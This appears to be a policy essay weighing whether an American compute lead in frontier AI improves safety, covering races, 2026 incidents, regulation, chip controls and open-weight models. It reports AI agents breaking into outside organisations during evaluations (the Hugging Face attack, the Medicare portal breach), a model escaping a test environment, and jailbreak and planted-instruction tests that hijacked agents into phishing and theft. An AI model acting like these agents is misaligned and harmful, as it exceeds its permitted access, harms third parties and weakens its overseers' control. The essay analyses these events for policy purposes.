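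Abiri's evidence on the effects of regulation comes mainly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut approval times by 40 per cent for firms in a supervised testing scheme. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Abiri takes these as signs that clear procedures can speed up innovation. He acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks over $50 billion a year.

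These examples suggest that oversight need not be slow, but they are weak evidence about frontier AI. Scott Alexander's estimate is more relevant, and it puts the cost of ordinary safety rules at about 1 per cent of training costs. A speed limit on research, however, is meant to slow development. Supporters of "win first" therefore probably overestimate the cost of ordinary safety rules, but they are probably right that a speed limit would sacrifice some progress.

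The claim that being first makes a country more secure is the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic gives the best example to support this claim. Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, and because an American company built it, Firefox's developers and other selected partners could use it for defence first. If a Chinese laboratory had built a similar system first, Beijing would have had first access to those capabilities.

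However, this benefit came from using the lead carefully. Anthropic limited access to the model while defenders repaired their software, whereas a company that released everything immediately would have given attackers the same tool. Stafford and colleagues mention an older case in which criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the American government had developed. Being first can clearly improve a country's security, but this doesn't show that a country should postpone safeguards to be first.

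### Would a closer race be worse?

The leader would not necessarily become more careful if its rival caught up. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a neck-and-neck race would put American and Chinese companies under more pressure to release models without proper testing, and would make governments more reluctant to regulate. It wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also improve the chances of productive talks with China about safety.

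The models of races between states support this argument, except where the states are very hostile and the follower is close enough to gamble. But a longer lead over China would not change the gaps between American companies.

The effect of a longer lead on safety depends on how the leader gains it. In the Armstrong model, the safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so doubling the gap doubles safety only if enmity stays the same. Export controls could increase both. Arbel and Tokson warn that treating AI as a race can create the hostility it assumes, because each side sees the other's investment as a threat. If both governments already think that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity is at its maximum and a longer lead would increase safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that enmity is that high. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence,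 but they think it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume Washington would treat safety as an important goal. A government that cared mainly about dominance could use the same time to get further ahead.

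## Does faster development at the frontier cause harm the leader cannot manage alone?

A country that used its lead for safety might still be unable to deal with all the harm its developers cause abroad. ITIF gives the examples of models that help someone design a biological weapon or carry out automated cyberattacks, which could hurt people far from the model's developer. Economists call an effect like this, good or bad, a spillover. The argument that spillovers are too much for any one country has four premises:

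1. A compute lead speeds up work at the frontier.
2. Faster work at the frontier causes more spillovers and leaves other countries less time to prepare.
3. The harm falls where the leading country has no authority.
4. Managing the harm takes information and legal powers that others hold.

Critics of the slack argument conclude that the leader cannot manage the harm alone, however many chips it has. This conclusion depends little on how quickly the leader develops AI, because even a slow leader would need other governments' help if the harm falls abroad and those governments hold the powers needed to deal with it. Speed affects how often and how urgently it would need that help.

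### Does more compute have to mean faster progress?

A compute lead raises the maximum speed of research, but the leader can choose to work below that maximum. Parrack argues that the United States has room to do so. American companies have so far slowed down only briefly, mostly after accidents. In practice, a compute lead has therefore generally meant faster development, but it does not have to.

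Slower research would not remove every risk that comes with having more chips. The expected number of accidents is the number of agent runs multiplied by the chance that a run causes an accident. A leader that moved chips from training new models to testing existing ones might run as many agents as before. OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites while the company was evaluating a model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Extra testing makes other countries safer only if the developer contains the tests properly.

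Other countries seem to have less time to prepare than they used to. In May 2026 the Australian government warned its agencies that frontier AI was cutting the time attacks take from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Security agencies also warned in June that AI was shortening the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers use it, Cyber Daily reported.

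It is harder to show that faster development at the frontier is making attacks more common. *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 per cent. The agency calls AI an unprecedented threat, but the count doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. The agency also said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies.

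Slower development at the frontier would help only those countries that used the extra time. In May, Australia advised fixing long-neglected security basics and told agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected. A government can do that work without the leader's help. Faster progress also has benefits abroad. In October, international security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australia took down several government websites to patch them.

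### The accidents of 2026

The accidents of 2026 are the best available evidence of where the harm falls. The largest was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

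Parrack lists five other organisations whose systems or data OpenAI's agents reached or misused over the same summer:

| Affected organisation | Country | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | United States | Broke into its systems |
| Census Bureau | United States | Collected data without permission |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | United States | Reposted its data |
| A software wiki | Germany | Took it over as a message board |
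| Medicare statistics portal | Australia | Retrieved non-public data |
| New South Wales parks app | Australia | Gained access |

Anthropic has had accidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Half of the organisations in the table are American. In those cases, the United States had authority over both the developer and the victim, so the premise that harm falls outside the leader's reach is only partly true. The American share may differ among the more than 100 organisations worldwide that OpenAI has notified.

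The harm was also small in at least some of these cases. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records in the Australian breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. Most of the concern is about what a more capable agent could do in the same position.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach?

The Australian case is unusually well documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament on 23 November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the sequence of events from those documents.

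An unreleased OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. This happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

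| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
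| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes the terms of a rapid review | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |
| 10 November | The government announces new laws and a regulator | 144 |

Probably nobody knew about the breach for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI discovered it while searching records of billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

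Australia caused the final nine days of delay. OpenAI sent its email to a public address for reporting security flaws, and Services Australia's staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They took until the fifth day to confirm the weakness. The country's cyber security coordinator and its AI Safety Institute, which were supposed to handle this kind of problem, did not learn of it before the prime minister's office did.

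An attacker who needed only hours could have done a lot of damage in that time. A slower frontier would have given Services Australia more time to repair the portal before the breach, but it would not have made anyone read the email sooner.

### Who had legal power, and who could act?

No Australian law required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could decide for themselves whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

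Criminal law was not much more useful. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

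The difficulty is probably intent. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to break into the portal, and an agent isn't a person whom a court can punish. The government's review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

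Services Australia and OpenAI could also each address only part of the problem. Services Australia could repair its portal, and had begun to by 14 September, but it could not inspect the model, search OpenAI's records for other breaches or make the company contain its next test. OpenAI could do those things but could not repair the portal.

After the breach became public, OpenAI changed its procedures before any new law required it to. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring had already allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI took 83 days to give notice of the Medicare portal breach.

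In early advice sent to Albanese on 12 October, the inquiry recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

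The government took up much of this advice on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note from an Australian law firm, describes the proposed duties of frontier companies that want to operate in the country. They would have to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with rule changes. A new regulator could impose large penalties.

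The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 and has not yet defined "frontier company", "reportable incident" or "rapidly". The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models and investigate the incidents.

### Overlapping jurisdictions

At least five kinds of organisation helped govern, or could have helped govern, the agent that entered the Medicare portal. None had both the information and the legal power to deal with the whole problem.

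| Organisation | What it could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Company: OpenAI | Stop its agents, search its records and notify victims | Nothing in Australian law made it notify anyone |
| Testing partners: METR, the UK AI Security Institute | Examine models and investigate accidents | They need the developer's consent |
| Home regulator: the United States | Make rules for OpenAI's training and testing | The White House accord of September is voluntary |
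| Affected state: Australia | Repair the portal and investigate possible crimes | It depended on OpenAI for evidence, and had no AI regulator |
| European Union | Demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers | It has no authority over harm in Australia, and limited reach before release |

The European Union's powers come from its AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. These powers look more useful for the German wiki than for the Australian portal. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers accidents involving unreleased models.

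Britain has expertise but little power. The UK institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found gaps in British law in areas including access to models, incident reporting and the power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training. The regulator could not easily enforce an order against a company's data centre in Texas, though it could probably keep that company's products out of Britain.

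Responsibilities overlap within countries as well. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. In Australia, five public bodies took part in the review of the Medicare breach. The breach of the parks app concerned a state government as well as the federal one. The review's remit, set out in the *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C), included which officials should have told which others.

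Governments could avoid some of the overlap by accepting one another's evaluations, so that a company could go through one thorough inspection instead of a dozen. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry's final report suggests that companies training models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

Punishment would still be difficult to reconcile with disclosure, because a company that expects a fine for every accident has a reason not to look for accidents. The inquiry therefore recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on what companies must report to the authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish companies for what they found, but in the Medicare case they might have found nothing without OpenAI's email.

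### What the accidents say about compute

American companies developed the agents in all the accidents described above. This may be because they run more agents, because their agents are more capable, or because they disclose more of their accidents. Only the first two would support the claim that a compute lead causes harm abroad.

The number of runs could easily affect how much harm a company causes. Suppose that OpenAI's search covered two billion runs and found 100 affected organisations, or one for every 20 million runs. At that rate, a company that had 3.5 times its rival's compute and ran 3.5 times as many agents would affect 3.5 times as many organisations. It would have to make each run 71 per cent less likely to cause an accident to do no more harm than its rival.

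With accidents this rare, it is also hard to tell whether one company is more careful than another. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI's agents got into data on at least five such sites, by Information Age's count. Five breaches in two billion runs is one in 400 million. If Anthropic's agents were just as likely to cause a breach and it checked 300 million runs, it would still have a 47 per cent chance of finding none. The real chance could be quite different, because a transcript may not match one run and the five breaches may be related. Even so, Anthropic's failure to find a breach in Australia is only weak evidence that its agents are safer.

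Greater capability probably explains some accidents better than others. Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super-sophisticated", so agents from a company several months behind OpenAI might also have carried them out. An attack involving hundreds of cooperating agents probably required more advanced models.

Differences in disclosure alone could explain much of the pattern. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records, so a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

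This makes the lack of known Chinese accidents hard to interpret. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese state media widely covered the Hugging Face attack and that a senior cybersecurity official cited the American accidents when warning of "extreme loss of control". It mentions no similar accident at a Chinese company. The closest thing it mentions is an official warning that tools such as OpenClaw, a popular agent, could expose Chinese users to data leaks.

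Chinese companies have less compute and probably run fewer agents, so they may well have had fewer accidents. According to Chan, they think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off, partly because they are short of compute. But as of 2025, most leading Chinese laboratories had not published even a safety evaluation, so there is little reason to expect them to disclose accidents.

No study seems to have compared developers' accident rates with their compute or pace of development. A useful comparison would need the number of agent runs, the capability of the models and the share of its records that each company had searched. Without those figures, mandatory reporting could make the most diligent companies look the most dangerous, because they would find and report more of their accidents.

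### Could American rules have prevented most of these accidents?

The accidents began in tests or training runs at American companies, so American rules could probably have prevented most of them. The US government could have required developers to contain their agents, monitor them in real time and report breaches immediately. OpenAI says it now does the last two, and it did not need a treaty or a foreign regulator's permission to start.

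A compute lead gives the leading country more authority over AI development, because a government can regulate the companies and data centres in its own territory. Australia is encouraging companies to train models there partly because it would give officials more "access and influence".

The leader also has enough compute for safety work. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 chips to search 50 petabytes of records for accidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If each chip needed about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025 could have run about 950,000 chips, and the search would use less than 1 per cent of them. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's compute used to improve alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage".

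These points strongly suggest that the leader could have managed the accidents of 2026. Much of the jurisdictional complexity also exists because the leader did not prevent them. Australia began designing its own reporting rules and criminal offences after an American company's agent entered an Australian system and the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

But prevention at the source has to keep improving. Suppose that American rules made each run ten times less likely to cause an accident, while the number of runs grew fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute. Accidents would return to their old level after about 20 months. Any foreign country still affected by an accident would have the same work to do, starting with finding out about it. American rules also wouldn't stop followers from building unsafe models.

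The United States also has less reason to prevent harm abroad than at home. American companies would bear the cost of stricter containment, while people in countries like Germany and Australia would get part of the benefit. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety measures. Affected countries can provide some of the missing incentive themselves if companies want to do business there. OpenAI sent Kwon to Sydney to apologise, set up a local taskforce and said it would support mandatory reporting before Australia had a law it could enforce against the company.

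## Can the leader contain dangerous systems built in other countries?

A country that controls its own laboratories still faces risks from systems built elsewhere. It can try to delay foreign models, keep its own models' capabilities from leaking into them, or defend against people who misuse them. How well these measures work depends largely on how quickly a capability spreads after the leader first develops it.

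### Staying ahead while others catch up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) starts from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown use "compute efficiency" to mean the performance a developer gets for its money, which rises when chips get cheaper and when better algorithms need fewer operations.

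Rising efficiency makes any given capability cheaper each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a fixed budget buy a better model each year, so the largest spenders reach new capabilities first (the performance effect). Because both happen at once, a leader can stay ahead indefinitely without containing dangerous systems built in other countries.

Suppose China has a ninth of America's compute, neither country adds chips, and both use equally good methods. If efficiency grows threefold a year, China can train today's best American model in two years, because 3 × 3 = 9. If it grows sixfold, China needs about 15 months. The United States would have better models by then and would still be just as far ahead. The table extends the calculation to much smaller developers. Its middle column uses a growth rate of 3.9-fold a year, which combines common estimates for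 algorithms (2.8-fold) and hardware (1.4-fold).

| Developer's compute, relative to the leader's | Threefold growth a year | 3.9-fold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 2 years | 19 months | 15 months |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| One millionth | 12.6 years | 10.1 years | 7.7 years |

For many risks, when a follower country develops a dangerous capability matters more than how far it trails the leader. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous even if the leader has a better one.

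Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap itself eventually shrinks. They use a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective compute used in training, and 1.7 is the lowest loss that any amount of compute can reach. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30 per cent of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

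One paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts from the same budget and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. By its formula, the gap in loss between their models peaks after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the other developer, but the gap is less than half its peak.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that there may be a "governance window" in which a few large organisations are far ahead of everyone else. During this window, regulators can concentrate on those few, and the organisations can learn to handle powerful models before such models are everywhere. The researchers also suggest that a safe organisation could lengthen the window by investing more heavily, which is nearly the opposite of pacing. The organisation would have more time before others caught up,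 but the dangerous capability would exist sooner. Such a window also lets a small group accumulate power.

The evidence outside the formula is mixed. Among commercial models, cheap ones have been catching up with the best, but the paper describes its data on training as "inconclusive", and the gap there may be constant or growing. The formula describes how well models imitate human text. The paper leaves open whether it holds for newer methods such as reinforcement learning, or in contests where a small advantage decides who wins. Cybersecurity is such a contest, so the leader's edge may last longer there.

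### How capabilities get out

The waiting times in the table apply only to developers who use models they trained themselves. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the waiting times no longer matter, because anyone can download the weights and use the model without paying to train it.

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. By downloading GLM-5.2, a small group could therefore have the cyber abilities of the February frontier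 by June. On the table's figures, a group with a millionth of the leader's compute would need 8 to 13 years to train such a model itself.

The delay may be shortening for the most dangerous skills. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer said in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. Exploits are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The claim is second-hand and implies very fast improvement. In July, CAISI scored Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at only 21 per cent on a test of building exploits, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview.

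Criminals already use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that CrowdStrike, a security company, found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also found that Chinese open-weight models are widespread in American businesses and hard to trace, because users can rename a model and build it into other products.

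Distillation is slower and less complete than downloading a model, because the follower still has to train its own. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Practitioners such as Beren and Lambert don't accept a claim that strong. The committees add that American firms supply some of the data used to train Chinese models. Anthropic notes that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute to work well, so chip controls limit it too.

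Stealing the weights would give a follower the whole model at once. There is more evidence that such a theft was possible than that one has happened. RAND found that laboratories were not on track to protect themselves against a state. A thief would still need chips to run the model. With a ninth of America's compute, China could run about a ninth as many copies. That limit would matter for a national cyber campaign but much less for a single dangerous use.

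The evidence for smuggling is better. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

These routes reinforce one another, because a laboratory that catches up with the help of distilled data or smuggled chips can publish the resulting model's weights. People who could not have distilled a model or smuggled chips themselves then have access to the same capability. American companies can keep their own weights private, but this affects only who publishes first.

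### How safe are Chinese models?

Anthropic cites a 94 per cent compliance rate for DeepSeek's R1-0528, against 8 per cent for American models. The figures come from tests that CAISI published in September 2025, which used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The testers also planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

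Newer results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused to build an exploit when CAISI presented it as an ordinary technical task. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

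A week after that model's evaluation came out, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the new model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work either. The testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this suggests a danger mainly to small, badly protected organisations.

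The American models in the capability tests ran with some safeguards switched off so that testers could measure their full capabilities. The public can't switch off those safeguards, but anyone can remove the ones in an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House committees. An attacker might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one. Because users can remove the safeguards, CAISI treats its refusal tests on GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it. Hall (2026) points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

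Some caution is warranted because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and declared that "American AI dominates" when it announced the DeepSeek results. But the mixed results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the tests are not simply propaganda.

Outsiders know much less about what Chinese developers find in their own tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and many of the 857 may have been minor releases. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

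China's rules also limit what outsiders can learn about AI incidents there. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that its model had found, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese technical papers describe agents that misused network access and crashed internal systems, but none reports an agent attacking an outside organisation. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment, but this happened at the UK AI Security Institute, and the model did not attack other companies' websites.

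The most important recent change came in October 2026, when China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. By late November, according to Ding and Anderson, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive abilities, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its new flagship private. Z.ai had warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Removing attack material from training does not make a model safe, but it changes the weights themselves, which an American safeguard cannot do to a Chinese model. Beijing seems to have acted partly because it now regards offensive abilities as strategic assets, so its restrictions may be weak evidence of how China will handle loss of control.

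### What chip controls can slow

Export controls slow the training of large models and limit how many copies a follower can run. In the Pilz model, halving a follower's compute delays it by about eight months if efficiency grows threefold a year (log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years), or by under five months with sixfold growth. Another halving would add the same delay, but the access effect would continue, as rising efficiency lets more actors reach a given capability.

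The controls cannot restrict models that people have already downloaded, and they do little to restrict specialised models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and needed about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, developed the same year. They think similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons.

Closing gaps in the controls also takes time, even at home. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. The Senate had not passed the bill by May, and the Commerce Department did not issue its own rule until November. If efficiency tripled each year, the computing power needed to match a given model would have fallen by about 60 per cent in those ten months.

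The United States relies on other countries to help make the chips. Anthropic credits the American lead to companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. TSMC manufactures the most advanced processors in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea is another major supplier, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Anthropic also wants tighter restrictions on ASML's older type of machine, including on servicing and maintenance, which would work much better with the Dutch government's agreement.

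Washington can press allies to agree because its rules also cover foreign products made with American technology. But in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, Paul Triolo says the first large set of controls, in October 2022, pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will. When he wrote, both were still resisting parts of the policy, such as restrictions on what their own citizens may do. Their companies lose sales in China, and Triolo puts the total cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars.

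Relying on chips made in Taiwan also makes the lead vulnerable. If a blockade or war stopped production there, existing American data centres would keep running, but the United States would lose far more new chips than China would, because it buys far more of them.

The United States writes the main export rules but needs other countries to help enforce them. Its lead in compute gives it a strong position among those countries, but the lead would not last long without their help.

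### Deciding who may use American models

A government can also restrict access to models directly. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

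The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no easy way to sort customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. On 30 June the department told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence, which ended the restrictions after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

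The episode shows that the leader can act quickly and without anyone else's consent. During the shutdown, nobody could distil the two models through ordinary accounts. But the shutdown lasted only 18 days, less than a tenth of a seven-month lead, and the order had no effect on Chinese models or on open weights anywhere. The order also locked out defenders in the countries whose factories and governments the chip controls depend on.

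Vetting users works better than selecting them by nationality, because it can keep a model from most attackers while letting defenders use it, as with Mythos Preview. But vetting foreign users takes local knowledge. An American company can probably recognise a large Korean bank, but it may need the Korean authorities to tell it which small software supplier the bank relies on.

### Defending against what gets out

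Defence is the leader's only tool against models already on other people's computers. In Pilz's framework, the performance effect gives the largest investors a better model than attackers have, and their chips let them run more copies of it. Whether that is enough depends on how large this advantage is, whether the technology favours attack or defence, and whether the law lets defenders act.

In cybersecurity, if the best American model can find a certain kind of flaw in February and anyone can download an open-weight model with similar abilities in June, defenders have four months to find and repair those flaws. A longer lead would give them more time, and so would delaying the release of weights. But the owners of the vulnerable systems still have to install the repairs, and many of those owners are abroad.

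Defenders may also need permission for their AI systems to act on sensitive networks without waiting for a person. Pilz and colleagues warn that this creates its own risks, and after the summer of 2026 a foreign ministry might reasonably hesitate to let an American agent act that freely on its network.

Defending against biological attacks looks harder. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They suggest controlling what an attacker needs after getting the design, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. The United States can require these measures of its own suppliers, but an attacker could still order from a country that doesn't screen, so the defence depends on suppliers everywhere.

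If the most advanced models are hard to control, the leader can't safely rely on them for defence. It might recognise the danger and refuse to deploy such a model, but the access effect would keep lowering the cost of building one until someone less careful could afford it. This delay would be very valuable if the leader used it to learn how to control such systems and others adopted the method. Otherwise, another developer would have the accident instead.

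### Threats, and what they might provoke

A leader could also threaten its rival, for example with sanctions or sabotage if the rival trains a certain kind of system. A threat might change a government's deliberate decisions, but it cannot prevent an accident or deter a criminal who has downloaded a model and cannot be found. The leader would also have to know what was happening inside foreign laboratories that publish few of their test results. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia, so watching or stopping that work would require the host countries' help.

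Other countries may also threaten the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a lead large enough to dictate terms would invite sabotage. Triolo is more concerned that as companies get close to AI that matches people at most tasks, neither the American nor the Chinese government will know how close the other country is. He thinks each may consider striking the other's data centres first, with cyberattacks or weapons. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to succeed with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

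He adds that a government that gave its chips to one or two favoured companies would make those companies targets. Calculations of research speed omit this drawback of pooling compute. His first recommendation is direct talks between the two governments about AI, but he also recommends publishing model weights to make development more transparent. Publishing the weights might reassure the two governments, but it would also permanently give everyone else all of the models' capabilities.

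Anthropic expects a large lead to have the opposite effect, because an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thinks that stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could secure it. The arithmetic makes that range reasonable. Without copying, the 11-fold compute lead that Anthropic cites for tighter controls would amount to 12 months if effective compute grew 11-fold a year, and 24 months if it grew 3.3-fold a year. At the 13-fold annual growth implied by IFP's estimate, it would amount to about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require a 169-fold compute lead.

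The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore depends on AI progress being fairly slow. Even then, the lead would only delay dangerous foreign systems. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match the American breakthroughs of 2028.

It is hard to judge how likely an attack would be. According to Triolo, China's retaliation up to May 2025 consisted of restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which are much less severe than bombing a data centre. But the American lead was then only months, and Beijing had little reason to think it would be decisive. The danger is probably greatest when a rival expects the lead to become decisive but still has time to stop it, much as the follower in Stafford and colleagues' model gambles only while it can still win. A lead that grew from seven months to 24 could pass through that period.

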